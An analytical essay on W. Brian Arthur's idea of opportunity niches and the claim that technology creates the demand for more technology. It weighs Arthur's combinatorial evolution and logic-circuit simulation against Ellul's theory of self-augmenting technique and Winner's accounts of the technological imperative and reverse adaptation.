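# Opportunity Niches and the Claim That Technology Creates the Demand for More Technology

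## What the claim says

An opportunity niche is a need, human or technical, that a new technology could profitably meet. The term comes from W. Brian Arthur, an economist and complexity theorist at the Santa Fe Institute. Arthur argues that existing technologies open most of these niches, because each one needs others to make it, run it and repair it. Technologies also cause problems that people then try to solve with more technology. Other thinkers go further and conclude that technology largely creates itself. They mean different things by this, and the car, a common example in this literature, helps to separate the meanings.

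### The car and what it needs

A car is not much use on its own. It burns petrol, so somebody has to find oil, drill for it, refine it and sell the petrol by the roadside. It bogs down in mud, so it needs paved roads, and it needs tyres that can take those roads at speed. Bios Group's *System and method for the synthesis of an economic web*, a patent that takes its account of the car from a 1993 book by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, adds traffic lights, repair shops, parts makers, emission controls and a system for judging traffic offences. Kauffman (2019), in *Innovation and The Evolution of the Economic Web*, adds motels, fast food restaurants and suburbs, whose residents in turn need cars to get to work. The car also removed some needs, since few people had any use for stables, public watering troughs or buggy whips once horses had left the roads.

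Refineries, filling stations, paved roads and repair shops are *supporting technologies* for the car, meaning technologies that people must have to make, power, distribute, maintain or control another one.

Better brakes met a different kind of need. The brakes on early cars were adequate for early engines, but engineers improved the engines, cars went faster, and the old brakes could no longer stop them safely. The economic historian Rosenberg (1969) uses this case in *The Direction of Technological Change* to show how one part of a machine can improve until the parts it depends on are inadequate, which directs attention to those parts. He calls the mismatch a technical imbalance. His household example is a hi-fi system, where a good amplifier is wasted on a poor loudspeaker.

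The catalytic converter is a case of *repair of harm*. It sits in the exhaust and turns carbon monoxide and other pollutants into less harmful gases. American carmakers fitted it widely from the 1975 model year because the Clean Air Act of 1970 required steep cuts in exhaust pollution. The converter then had a supporting need of its own, unleaded petrol, which refiners had to supply because lead ruins the catalyst.

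These categories apply to needs, and one device can meet more than one kind. A traffic signal is a supporting technology because it keeps cars moving through a junction, and a repair because it prevents some of the crashes that cars cause. Tyres support every car, but they become a lagging part when a new engine allows speeds at which they burst.

These needs also differ in urgency. People can't drive without fuel, but they can still drive slowly with weak brakes. A dirty exhaust doesn't stop or slow the motorist, so the need for a converter arises only because someone objects to the smog and has enough political power to act. The need to repair harm therefore depends on a human judgement, which is easy to miss when the converter appears in the same list as the refinery.

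### Technology, need and demand

A *technology* is a means to a human purpose. The *stock of technology* is all the technologies available to a society at a given time. In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur asks readers to imagine a larger "collective" that includes everything people have ever used. A method that everyone has forgotten belongs to Arthur's collective but not to the stock.

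Kauffman uses the example of a screw to distinguish two senses of *need*. A screw needs a screwdriver, because without one nobody can drive it in. This is a technical need, whereas people's need to fasten things together is a human one. Saying that a screw or a car "needs" something is shorthand for saying that anyone who wants to use it for its purpose must also have that other thing.

Technical needs depend on the stock of technologies that already exist. Scientific American's *The Evolving Web of Future Wealth* describes a hypothetical firm that spent vast sums in 1910 on inventing the television remote control. The device would have been useless and unprofitable because there were no television sets, no choice of channels and no audience. A few decades later it had an obvious use because the stock of technologies had changed, though people's reluctance to get up presumably had not changed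 much.

Need also differs from demand, which requires somebody able and willing to pay. An opportunity niche is a need that someone could *profitably* meet, and many serious needs fail that test. Gordon (2010), in *An -ology of technology*, a review of Arthur's book, observes that anti-ageing creams will evolve more frenziedly than cheap mosquito nets. Gordon complains that Arthur pays too little attention to the economic interests and politics that determine which needs inventors work on. This criticism applies to every version of the claim, because knowing what technologies need is not enough to tell which of those needs anyone will pay to meet.

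Demand also divides into two kinds. *Final demand* is demand for what people want for its own sake. *Derived demand* is demand for something because people need it to produce or run something else. A family that wants to drive to see its grandparents needs petrol, the filling station needs tankers to supply the petrol, and the tanker factory needs welding equipment to build the tankers. National accounts treat the household's purchase as final demand, so they count the petrol as final. For the question of where demand begins, it is better to treat only the wish to see the grandparents as final, which makes the petrol derived and, for most owners, the car as well. For a collector who never drives the car, the car itself is final.

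### Four readings

Alan Dix (2012), in *books*, a blog post comparing Arthur's book with an earlier one by the historian George Basalla, asks whether technology ultimately serves human needs or has dynamics of its own, with people perhaps only "cogs in its wheels". Put like that, the question seems to offer two answers. There are more, because the claim that technology creates the demand for more technology comes in four strengths:

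1. Technologies need other technologies.
2. Much of the demand for new technology comes from existing technology.
3. That demand could sustain growth without human wants.
4. People cannot redirect or stop the process.

The car example makes reading 1 obvious. Gordon asks whether anyone before Arthur had seriously doubted that technologies arise from other technologies, and it would be just as hard to find someone who doubts that technologies need one another. The contentious readings come later in the list.

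Reading 2 is a claim about quantity. The car's needs make a long list, but finding what share of demand they represent would require comparing demand of that kind with demand for things people would want whatever technology already existed, such as relief from pain or a dry place to sleep. The result would also depend on what one counts. A great many transactions are between firms, which buy steel for presses, presses for body panels, and panels for cars, but the reason behind these purchases is that people want to go somewhere. Counts of transactions and of reasons can both be right, so a person can hold that most demand for new technology comes directly from existing technology and that all of it ultimately depends on final demand. Arthur's position allows for both views. Arthur compares technology to a coral reef, which builds itself through the activity of small organisms, and calls it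 self-producing on the condition that "we bracket human activity and take it as given".

Reading 3 requires technology to create demand without any human activity. If people lost all interest in travelling and in having goods brought to them, petrol sales would stop, refineries would close, and the firm that makes valves for refineries would lose its customers. The derived demand would disappear all along the chain. Kauffman, who gives technical needs a very large part in economic growth, still holds that demand ultimately depends on human purposes. A defender of reading 3 has to describe a closed loop in which refineries need trucks, trucks need refineries, and the loop keeps growing without any human end user. Whether such a loop could sustain itself is partly a mathematical question.

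Defining technology as a means to a human purpose does not rule out reading 3, because demand for a technology may outlast the purpose it was built for. For the car, the closest example is the suburb. Cars made it practical to live far from work, and living far from work made cars necessary. The commuter's need for a car is a real human need, but it would hardly exist without earlier cars. One point of disagreement between the parties is how to classify wants that technology itself has produced. Even here, though, the commuter wants to get to work, and without that wish, living far from work would not create a need for cars.

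Reading 4 is about whether people can control the process, which is a separate question from where demand comes from. A city can close its centre to cars and a government can tax petrol, however many needs the car has. Reading 4 could also be true while reading 3 was false, because all demand might come from people and the process might still be beyond anyone's power to stop. For example, a commuter who would rather not drive may have to because there is no bus.

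Someone could get from reading 1 to reading 4 by adding two premises: that people must meet whatever needs a technology has, and that they cannot drop the technology. Kauffman explicitly rejects the first, saying that existing goods enable the next ones but do not cause them. The car made a roadside motel a good business idea, but somebody still had to have the idea and find the money. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul comes close to asserting both premises in *The Technological Society* (1964). He holds that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization, and that a person choosing between two methods merely registers which is more efficient. The car's need for petrol does not support these large claims about history and human choice, so anyone who accepts them has to do so on other grounds.

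### How much the word "technology" covers

Technology in the *narrow sense* means devices and software. In the *broad sense* it also includes methods and forms of organization, and therefore training, management and law. The definition of technology as a means to a human purpose fits both senses. Arthur uses the broad sense, listing organizational forms as technologies alongside components and algorithms. Ellul also uses the broad sense, but his term is "technique", which he applies to propaganda, office routine and schooling as well as engines.

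The choice matters most for the claim, made in many forms, that only technology meets technology's needs. In Ellul's version, technique "poses primarily technical problems which consequently can be resolved only by technique". Head-on car collisions can be used to test the claim. One of the cheapest remedies is a rule that everybody keeps to the same side of the road, which is older than the car and requires no equipment to follow. Driving lessons also prevent collisions, by making drivers more skilled.

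In the narrow sense of "technology", the sentence is false, because people met a good part of the need that cars created with a convention and some teaching. In the broad sense, the convention and the teaching are also technologies, since they are means to a human purpose, and the sentence is true. But almost any response to the need would then confirm it, including a speed limit, a tax, a training course or a better-run police force. Only putting up with the crashes or driving less could count against it, and even driving less is technology if a planner arranges it. In the broad sense, the sentence is nearly true by definition, so we learn little about cars from it.

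Ellul's reply to the American writer Lewis Mumford shows the effect. Mumford had suggested that the best organization would tend to reduce the use of certain machines, which seems to count against a self-expanding technology because people would be replacing equipment with better arrangements. Ellul agrees but replies that the "best organization" is itself technique. That is correct on Ellul's definition, under which a society that scrapped half its machines and organized itself well would have advanced technically. A reader who took "technique" to mean machinery would wrongly conclude that the society had gained machines.

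Either sense is acceptable. The narrow one leaves out much of what made the car usable, including insurance and the highway code, so an account of the car's needs limited to hardware would be a poor one. The broad one covers these, but it raises the count for reading 2, because the needs of courts, schools and ministries are now included among the needs of technology. It also complicates reading 4. If laws are technologies, a parliament that bans leaded petrol adds a technology in order to remove one, and it becomes hard to say what would count as giving one up. It is a mistake, though, to switch senses partway through an argument, for example by counting traffic courts and driving tests to show that every problem of the car has called for more technology, then concluding that the future must hold ever more machines.

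### Who holds which reading

Three more positions belong beside those of Arthur, Ellul and Rosenberg. Basalla's *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) traces how new artefacts descend from older ones. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that past societies collapsed because solving their problems took more and more resources. A group of economists studies general-purpose technologies, such as the computer, which many industries use, which keep improving, and which prompt their users to invent further. Users must devise software, products and new ways of organizing before they benefit from a new technology, and the group calls this work co-invention. *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use* (2010), by Bresnahan, a member of the group, examines how early inventions, once on the market, change what people know about the opportunities for later ones.

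| Who | Nearest reading | Sense of "technology" | Position in one line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arthur | 2 | Broad | Existing technologies open most of the niches for new ones, and human inventors fill them. |
| Ellul | 4 | Broad | Technique grows out of the existing state of technique, and people neither steer nor reverse it. |
| Rosenberg | 1, and 2 in part | Mostly narrow | Lagging parts point inventors to particular problems, while the ultimate incentives are economic. |
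| Co-invention economists, such as Bresnahan | 2 in part | Narrow for the technology, broad for what users add | A general-purpose technology pays only after its users have done much inventing of their own. |
| Basalla | 1 | Narrow | New artefacts come from old ones, and human wants and fancies do more than necessity to prompt them. |
| Tainter | 2 in part | Broad | Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, which costs more and in time returns less. |

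## Arthur: existing technology opens niches for new technology

Arthur argues that people build every new technology out of existing ones, and that existing technologies also create most of the needs that new ones meet. Arthur makes a much better case for the first claim, about supply, than for the second, about demand. The computer model that Arthur built to test the theory also bears mostly on the supply claim.

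### How new technologies come from old ones

Every technology solves some problem, and its inventors have to use components and methods that already exist or that existing ones can produce. Arthur's lecture slides *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution* (2016) use the laser printer as an example. In 1972 Gary Starkweather wanted to print images from a computer, and one possible approach was to "paint" them with a laser onto the drum of a Xerox copier. That raised the smaller problems of modulating the laser and moving the beam very fast. A mirror could move the beam, but its facets had to line up, which Starkweather managed optically. The finished printer combined a laser, a digital processor and the copying process, all of which already existed.

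Once a new device works, it can become a component of the next one. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, an August 2009 magazine essay, Arthur calls this process combinatorial evolution and contrasts it with Darwin's mechanism. Variation and selection can explain how helicopters and mobile phones improved once they existed, but not how the jet engine originated, because no series of small changes to a piston engine would have produced one.

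People create new technology by putting newly discovered natural effects to use as well as by rearranging old parts. If they only rearranged old parts, every modern machine would be some arrangement of flint and cord. Radar, for instance, relies on the fact that metal objects reflect radio waves. Arthur argues that people need existing technology to use such effects too. The engineers who built radar needed high-frequency transmitters, circuits and receivers to capture the reflections.

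Arthur argues that even penicillin, an apparent counterexample because it began with a mould, depended on existing technology. Turning Fleming's discovery into a treatment took existing biochemical processes to isolate the active substance, others to purify it, and others to produce and deliver it. Arthur admits that it is partly a matter of taste which of these count as penicillin's "parents", and I think this admission matters more than Arthur allows.

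If the technologies an invention comes from include the methods used to make it, it is hard to imagine an invention that doesn't depend on existing technology. The supply claim is then true of almost any invention, so it does little to explain why one appeared and another did not. It is more useful for explaining the order in which inventions appear, since nobody could have built a jet engine before there were compressors, gas turbines and precise machine tools.

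### From the triode to the computer

The main historical example in Arthur's book is the triode, a vacuum tube with three electrodes. In the early 1900s Lee de Forest was looking for a better way to detect radio signals, and added a third electrode to the diode, a two-electrode tube. He hoped the new tube would amplify the signals, which were weak at the time. It did not do so on its own, but in 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, built a working amplifier by combining the triode with other circuit components.

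A slightly different combination of coils, capacitors and resistors turned the amplifier into an oscillator, which generates radio waves of a single frequency. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, also list a third circuit, the heterodyne mixer, which shifts a signal from one frequency to another. Engineers combined these circuits with standard parts to make continuous-wave transmitters and receivers, which made radio broadcasting possible.

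The triode also worked as a switch. A small voltage on the third electrode could open or close it, and its two states could represent 0 and 1. Engineers wired such switches into logic circuits and used those circuits to build early computers. The whole sequence took about four decades.

Arthur's account is mostly about supply. He mentions needs in passing, noting that weak signals made amplification desirable and that people were keen to have a source of pure waves. Both needs came from radio, so they support the demand claim. The step to computers doesn't support it, because the triode made fast calculation possible but didn't create the need for it, which had other origins.

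Arthur (2013), in *Complexity economics*, distinguishes between making other technologies possible and creating a need for them. The vacuum tube "supplied" broadcasting, relay circuits, early computation and radar. Computers, once people had them, "demanded" data storage, programming languages, algorithms and solid-state switches.

### Where the niches come from

Arthur writes that "without the presence of unmet needs, nothing novel would appear in technology" (quoted in Goodreads' *The Nature of Technology Quotes*). Available parts don't by themselves give anyone a reason to build something. Some of these needs are human ones, such as food, transport and cures for diseases. Existing technologies also open niches of their own, and Arthur's book describes three ways this happens.

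Arthur describes three ways existing technology opens niches for new technology. First, any technology leaves room for a cheaper or better way of doing the same job. Second, each technology requires supporting technologies, which have requirements of their own. Third, technologies create problems that need solutions. As miners dug deeper in the seventeenth century, their shafts flooded, and mine owners wanted better pumps, which led to early steam engines. In a later example from the 2013 paper, the excesses of the Victorian mills led to child safety laws, rules on working conditions and modern labour unions. Aronson (2010), reviewing Arthur's book, also notes that technologies can solve the problems they were meant for and still create new ones.

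Arthur's account of the factory shows how supporting one technology creates a series of further needs. Textile machinery replaced hand work in cottages and created an opening for the factory system, in which the machines were only one component. Factory owners then needed power, ropes and pulleys to transmit it, ways to keep track of materials, bookkeeping, management and delivery. They also needed workers, who needed housing. These arrangements took a century or more to develop into the Victorian industrial system. About half of the needs listed are organizational, so the example supports the claim that technology creates demand for more technology much better if "technology" includes methods of organization than if it means only equipment.

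In the 2013 paper, Arthur sets out the whole process as six steps and illustrates them with the railway locomotive:

1. A new technology appears. Builders made the locomotive from the steam engine, boiler, cranks and iron wheels, around 1829.
2. It replaces older technologies, in this case horse-drawn trains.
3. It opens niches for supporting technologies and organization, such as the making of iron rails and the running of railways.
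4. The technologies it displaces fade, and their niches close. Canals and horse haulage withered.
5. It becomes a component of further technologies. The locomotive became part of the system for transporting goods.
6. Prices and incentives adjust across the economy.

Niches open in step 3 and close in step 4, so the total need not grow. Arthur says that the steps *can* set off a sequence that never ends, because each event may trigger others. Whether they do depends on how many further technologies each new one leads to on average. If the average were 0.8, a single invention would lead to a cascade of five technologies on average, counting itself, and the cascade would die out. If the average were above one, the cascade could go on indefinitely. Arthur describes a threshold of this kind for cascades in general, such as distress spreading from bank to bank, but gives no figure for technology.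 In an older passage, quoted in Athenarium's *Formation and the economy*, Arthur says only that new species provide niches for further species "under certain circumstances".

Arthur states the demand claim itself less guardedly: "Most of this demand comes from the needs of technologies themselves." He then lists the things a car needs. A list can show that technical needs are numerous, but not that they outnumber human ones. The count is especially uncertain for replacement niches, because it depends on how they are classified. If every technology opens a niche for a cheaper version of itself, as a lamp does for a cheaper lamp, then there are at least as many technical niches as technologies, and "most" follows almost automatically. But the person who buys the cheaper lamp wants light, which people wanted before there were lamps. Counting such niches as human needs would give a different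 majority.

### Autopoiesis and the coral reef

Arthur describes the collection of all technologies as *autopoietic*, or self-creating. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word for systems that produce themselves, such as living cells. Arthur concludes that every technology rests on a pyramid of earlier ones, that future technologies will derive from those that exist now, and that people would have built different things if they had found technologies in a different order. He also concludes that part of a technology's value lies in what it leads to. When Andy Grove, the head of Intel, was asked about the return on investment in internet commerce, he compared the question to asking Columbus about the return on the New World.

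All of this concerns the supply of technology. Arthur calls technology "autopoietic", but he does not mean that it is conscious or uses people for purposes of its own. Human inventors build it, which is the point of the comparison with a coral reef. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 138*, a podcast interview, Arthur also says that technology creates itself only with a great deal of human help, and he traces radical inventions to needs that people felt. For example, the designers of the jet engine wanted to fly in thinner air, and the developers of radar wanted to detect bombers.

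Arthur and Polak state the conditions most exactly in a note to their paper. They bracket human activity, meaning that they hold it constant and look at everything else, and they treat natural effects as something that existing technologies harness. Bracketing human activity is reasonable for studying which inventions are possible at a given time, since that depends largely on the available parts. It doesn't work for studying where demand comes from, because it rules out human wants and willingness to pay from the start, and these are among the possible answers. So autopoiesis doesn't support reading 3, on which technical demand could sustain growth without human wants. Ellul had earlier made a stronger claim that didn't bracket human activity.

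The reef comparison also has a weak point, because engineers and investors can turn a project down, whereas coral polyps do not consider whether to build. How much that freedom matters depends on whether it is people who combine existing technologies into new ones.

### A simulation with logic circuits

Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested combinatorial evolution in an artificial world where the technologies were logic circuits. A logic circuit converts one set of 0s and 1s into another. A truth table lists the correct output for every possible input, so it is easy to check whether a circuit does a particular job. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from the 2009 book, Arthur asks readers to picture this world as full of little logicians and accountants who want to add and compare things but have no way to do so.

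Most of the experiments began with a single component, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. At each step the computer picked up to 12 components, wired them together at random, and compared the result with a list of almost ninety needs, ranging from negation to the addition of two 8-bit numbers. It kept any circuit that came closer to meeting a need than all earlier circuits, or that did the same job as an existing circuit with fewer parts. These circuits became components for later steps.

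Keeping circuits that were almost correct helped the program build correct ones. One circuit, which Arthur and Polak call TECH-712, got two of the three output digits of a 2-bit adder right and the lowest one wrong. The program kept it and later added parts that fixed the error, producing a correct 2-bit adder.

The results depended heavily on the list of needs:

| Needs on the list | What the program found |
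| --- | --- |
| Full list | A 4-bit adder at best within 250,000 steps; some runs took over 675,000 steps to find one |
| Only needs useful for building adders | An 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps |
| The same short list without the full adder | Not even a 2-bit adder in a million steps |

A full adder adds two binary digits and a carry, so it is the natural unit for adding longer numbers. When the full adder was on the list of needs, the program sometimes found the 2-bit adder first. Arthur and Polak explain that circuits on the way to a full adder are also useful for a 2-bit adder. So the need could guide the search even before any circuit fully met it.

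Random wiring alone would have had practically no chance of finding the 8-bit adder. A circuit with *n* inputs has 2ⁿ possible input patterns, and with *m* outputs it can respond to each pattern in 2ᵐ ways, which gives (2ᵐ)^(2ⁿ) possible truth tables. An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, so its truth table is one of more than 10^177,554 possibilities. The program found it by meeting simple needs first and building on the results.

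Arthur's later accounts make the result look more general than it was. The book excerpt, the magazine essay and the 2016 slides all list the 8-bit adder among the results of runs of about 250,000 steps, without mentioning that Arthur and Polak got it by choosing a shorter list of needs. In the 2004 paper, runs with the full list got no further than a 4-bit adder in that many steps.

The program also reproduced patterns from the history of technology. Long quiet periods ended when a key circuit appeared. In one example, a full adder appeared after about 32,000 steps, and 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders followed quickly. A few circuits became parts of many others, while most had few uses. When a better circuit replaced an old one, components that only the old one had used also disappeared, sometimes in large avalanches, just as buggy whips disappeared along with buggies.

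### What the simulation leaves out

Arthur and Polak write that ideally agents living in the artificial world would generate the needs, but that they avoided this complication by listing useful functions themselves. Arthur calls this an "opportunity-niche list" and says it stayed unchanged for simplicity. The experiment therefore tests how a given set of needs guides combination, but it cannot test whether technologies generate needs, because no circuit could add a need to the list.

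The model includes only one of Arthur's three sources of niches, replacement, which occurs when a lower-cost circuit replaces a higher-cost one with the same function. The circuits don't need to be manufactured, powered or repaired, and they don't cause problems that other circuits must solve. Arthur and Polak mention a version in which harder needs are added to the list only after the program has met simpler ones. In that version, progress triggers new needs, but the experimenters still choose them.

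The missing-full-adder result also applies less directly to human invention than Arthur suggests. Arthur infers from it that radar might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication. But the program searched blindly, so it could only make progress toward needs on the list. An engineer who wanted an 8-bit adder could work out that a full adder would help and set out to design one, just as Starkweather worked out that the printer needed a fast-moving beam. People can come up with intermediate needs themselves, so they depend less on somebody else already having them.

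The method also doesn't work for every set of needs. When Arthur and Polak replaced the harder needs with random truth tables, the program often failed to meet them, and meeting random intermediate needs did little to help it meet harder ones. It did best when complicated functions repeated simple ones in a regular pattern, as adders do. Some real technologies have that structure, but the simulation doesn't show how many do.

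### Models in which goods make room for other goods

In the 2016 slides, Arthur complains that most studies of complex systems assume a fixed set of elements. He asks for studies of systems whose elements combine into new ones and "call forth" more elements. Later work has developed the idea of combination more than the idea of calling forth.

Roger Koppl, Stuart Kauffman and colleagues published the best-known example, *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, in 2018. In simplified form, the model is

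M(t+1) = M(t) + Σ αᵢ · C(M(t), i)

where M(t) is the number of goods at time t, C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, and αᵢ is the chance that such a combination gives a useful new good. Suppose that only pairs count and one pair in a thousand succeeds. Ten goods make 45 pairs, so a new good appears about once in 22 periods. A thousand goods make 499,500 pairs, which gives about 500 new goods in a single period. Koppl and colleagues use this pattern, a very long slow stretch followed by an explosion, to account for the Industrial Revolution.

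The equation has no separate term for demand. Whether anyone wants a new good is part of α, a number that the modellers choose, and in the model owning more goods does not change what people want. The model therefore elaborates the supply claim. *Creative Evolution in Economics* treats the same idea more abstractly. It concentrates on what people can know and do in an economy that keeps producing novelty, and its main propositions include that all action is entrepreneurial and that individuals can agree to disagree. Neither the model nor this paper helps to determine how much demand comes from technology. Arthur restates his own idea in *Combinatorial Evolution*, a chapter in SFI Press' *The Economy as an Evolving Complex System IV* (2026), which, according to the chapter's abstract, extends the combining mechanism to chemistry, mathematics, language and parts of biology.

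An older model comes closer to filling the gap. In *At Home in the Universe* (1995), Kauffman represents goods as strings of symbols, and a set of rules, a "grammar", specifies which strings can act on others to make new ones. A string can be a raw material, a tool or a product. For example, a hammer acts on nails and boards to make a joined pair of boards. A new string that is useful only with a second one opens a niche for the second, so Arthur's support need arises within the model and nobody has to list the niche by hand.

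Even so, Kauffman has to supply two things from outside the model. One is the grammar, which determines how many other goods each good needs, so the model can show what follows from dense technical needs but not how dense they are in a real economy. The other is each string's value to consumers, which determines which possible goods are worth making, since the best plan would be to produce nothing if consumers valued nothing.

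## Ellul: technology breeds itself and people serve it

Arthur holds human activity constant to study how technologies combine. Jacques Ellul also studies the people, and concludes that they no longer make much difference to the general course of technical progress. His argument, published in French in 1954 and translated into English as *The Technological Society*, is the best-known case for reading 4, on which people cannot redirect or stop the process.

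### What Ellul means by technique

Ellul defines technique as all rationally developed methods, in any area of life, that are as efficient as the current stage of development allows. According to a translator's note in *The Technological Bluff*, one of his later books, he reserves the French word *technologie* for the study of technique. Some English translations use "technology" for both technique and its study.

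Machines are only one kind of technique. Roman law is another, because the Romans perfected a few legal instruments and could apply them anywhere in the empire. Lenin turned politics into a technique by giving it a method that even a mediocre politician could use with fair results. Propaganda combines methods from communications, psychology, commerce and authoritarian government. Even magic is a technique, because a magician follows a fixed formula to get a predetermined result. Things people do from tradition, imagination or personal flair are not techniques.

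Ellul held that technique had not always dominated. The classical Greeks deliberately limited it because they valued balance and moderation. Medieval Christians asked whether a new method was righteous and did not think usefulness alone justified it. Technique came to dominate in the eighteenth century, when five conditions coincided: a long accumulation of techniques, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society loose enough to be reshaped, and a clear intention to pursue technical goals. Ellul's theory therefore concerns one civilization, and even there the start of the process depended partly on what people wanted.

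### Self-augmentation

Self-augmentation is Ellul's term for technical progress driven by the existing state of technique rather than by human decision. Thousands of people contribute small improvements, such as teachers who adjust their methods and factory workers who put ideas in the suggestion box. Once enough improvements accumulate, almost anyone with the right training could take the next step. Ellul's evidence is that researchers in different countries often reach the same result at about the same time. In 1939, for example, atomic research was almost equally advanced in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France.

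Ellul states two laws. The first is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization, and that techniques are lost only when a whole society collapses. He compares progress to counting, since one can always add 1. The law applies only to the whole body of techniques, which he calls the "ensemble", so any particular technique may stall. This qualification protects the law from many counterexamples, such as a country that gives up airships while it builds aeroplanes.

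The other law is that technical progress tends to be geometric, multiplying by a constant factor instead of adding a constant amount. Ellul's reason is that techniques combine, so a larger stock allows more combinations. That is true, but it isn't enough to make progress geometric, because the rate also depends on the share of combinations that lead to something useful, which Ellul doesn't estimate. Doubling the stock roughly quadruples the possible pairs. If a fixed share of them led to something useful, as in the example for Koppl and colleagues' model, progress would be faster than geometric. It would be geometric only if that share fell in inverse proportion to the stock, and slower if the share fell more steeply.

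Ellul gives one figure, that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half. Fifteen doublings multiply a number by almost 33,000. At the same rate, a million technicians would become eight billion in 130 years, about as many people as are now alive. So recruitment cannot sustain the progression for long. Ellul doesn't insist that it will last forever, and says that another century would be enough for his argument.

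Ellul's last point is that technique creates technical problems which only technique can solve. In this way, he writes, "technique engenders itself". His example is the kitchen disposal unit, which makes housework easier by grinding up food waste and washing it down the sink. The waste pollutes the rivers, and people then need a way to purify the water before they can drink it. Bacteria can break the waste down, but they need a great deal of oxygen, so somebody has to find a way of putting oxygen into the rivers.

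### People as recording devices

Ellul expects people to become a "recording device" that notes the effects techniques have on one another. He describes choosing between methods in the same way, and says a machine could make the same choice. People are still needed, but anyone with the training can fill the role. Samuel Butler and Marshall McLuhan also gave people a subordinate role, as the means by which machines reproduce.

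Ellul extends the argument to demand, claiming that consumers accept whatever technique can produce, which is false as stated. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, defend much of Ellul's theory but mention several products that failed, including the Apple Newton (an early handheld computer) and quadraphonic sound. Manufacturers could make these products, but most consumers did without them. Hanks and Hanks therefore take Ellul to mean that efficiency is the value by which a technological society justifies its techniques, even when particular products fail. This reading is more plausible, but it no longer implies that supply creates its own demand.

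### Winner's two mechanisms

In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) gives a more exact account, describing two mechanisms by which existing technology could come to govern what people do and want.

The *technological imperative* is the idea that a technology works only if people rebuild its surroundings to suit it. Anyone who chooses a means must also supply whatever it needs in order to work, as a screw needs a screwdriver. It may need supporting technologies, organization, or resources, and the resources may become scarce only because of the new technology. Winner observes that nobody was short of hearts until surgeons learned to transplant them. The rebuilding can also come first, as when the government of a poor country reshapes its institutions for industries it doesn't yet have.

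The imperative applies only to people who want the result and stick to the chosen means. Winner explains why this condition is easy to forget. Once people rely on electricity for most basic activities, building enough power stations seems plainly necessary, and anyone who objects looks malicious or mad. People could still use less electricity, but they stop seriously considering it.

The other mechanism is *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their ends to fit the available means. Winner's clearest example is the machine-scored examination. It measures only what students can show by marking squares on a sheet, and ambitious American students spent much of their final school year practising for it. By the 1970s educators feared that writing skills were declining because the test did not measure them. Schools had adopted the test to find out how well they were educating people, but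 it ended up influencing what they taught.

Large organizations also practise reverse adaptation on purpose. They control their markets, influence the agencies that regulate them, look for new missions when the old ones run out, advertise to create needs, and publicize threats or shortages that justify expansion. After the moon landings, NASA needed new projects to keep its teams and equipment together. Power companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis. Hanks and Hanks add that the US Congress changed the law to suit nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped plant operators' liability for accidents because full insurance would have cost them too much.

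Winner doesn't call the needs that advertisers stimulate false, because people really have them. He objects that these needs are not independent of the organizations that meet them. This supports reading 2, that much of the demand for new technology comes from existing technology, but not reading 3, that such demand could sustain growth without human wants. The demand Winner describes still depends on human wants, since managers and officials want revenue, contracts and jobs, and an advertisement achieves nothing unless somebody decides to buy.

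It is also unclear how common reverse adaptation is. Winner suggests measuring how much of the US federal budget, or of each consumer dollar, it accounts for, but he doesn't do so. His cases show that it happens, but they can't show that it is more common than the ordinary sequence, in which people first want something and then look for a way to get it.

### Does the river need more technology?

Ellul's claim about technical problems conflates two statements. The first is that a problem is technical, meaning that a device caused it and understanding it takes some chemistry. The second is that only a technical answer is possible. The polluted river is clearly a technical problem, but it has several possible answers.

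A town could pump air into the water or treat the sewage before it reaches the river. It could also ban disposal units. Less food waste would then enter the river, the bacteria would use less oxygen, and the water would recover by taking up oxygen from the air. Households would go back to putting their scraps in bins, which somebody would have to empty, and the ban would help only to the extent that disposal units caused the pollution. But the town would need no equipment it didn't have before the units went on sale.

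Ellul could reply that a ban is a technique, since he counts law and administration as techniques. That definition makes his claim nearly impossible to refute, as with the rule about keeping to one side of the road, but the claim then no longer supports self-augmentation. If a town can solve the problem by banning a device, the need for a technical solution is no reason to expect more devices.

The reply also doesn't cover everything the town does. Inspections and fines are methods, and officials can look for efficient ones, but deciding that a clean river matters more than a convenient sink is a judgement about ends. Nobody can make that judgement just by comparing the efficiency of two methods, because the disposal unit is efficient at clearing a kitchen and very bad at keeping a river clean.

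The example depends on two human wants. People bought the units because they wanted less housework, and the pollution mattered because they wanted to drink the water. Without the second want, nobody would look for a way to oxygenate the river. The example also stops after one round, since Ellul doesn't say what new problem the extra oxygen would cause. As with Arthur's cascades, the process could continue indefinitely only if remedies created, on average, at least one further need each. One example isn't enough evidence to establish whether they do.

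A better argument for Ellul is that the town *could* ban the units but won't. In *The Technological System* (1980), he argues that managers have little choice about adopting new methods, because competitors threaten private firms and public bodies face growing needs with shrinking resources. This fits the manufacturers of disposal units well, since a firm that stopped making them out of concern for the river would lose its customers to another. It fits the town council less well, because a ban applies to every seller at once. Governments face the same pressure as manufacturers when they compete with other governments, because they can't pass laws for their rivals. The pressure Ellul describes should therefore be strong for weapons and weak for kitchen appliances, so he chose his example from an area where his theory is least convincing.

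### Can an abstraction act?

Ellul often writes about technique as if it were a person. He says, for instance, that it refuses to tolerate moral judgements and sets its own limits. An obvious objection is that "technique" is only a collective name for things people do, so it can't literally refuse anything.

The best defence of Ellul is that he describes a pattern in what large numbers of people do. Winner traces this approach to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who treated a country's suicide rate as a social fact with social causes. Every suicide is an individual act, but someone can study why the rate rises or falls without denying that. Ellul likewise accepts that individuals act, but says their acts are not discernible "at the most general level of analysis". He adds that what individuals do or think has no influence at present on social, political or economic mechanisms. That is a stronger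 claim, and the comparison with suicide rates doesn't establish it.

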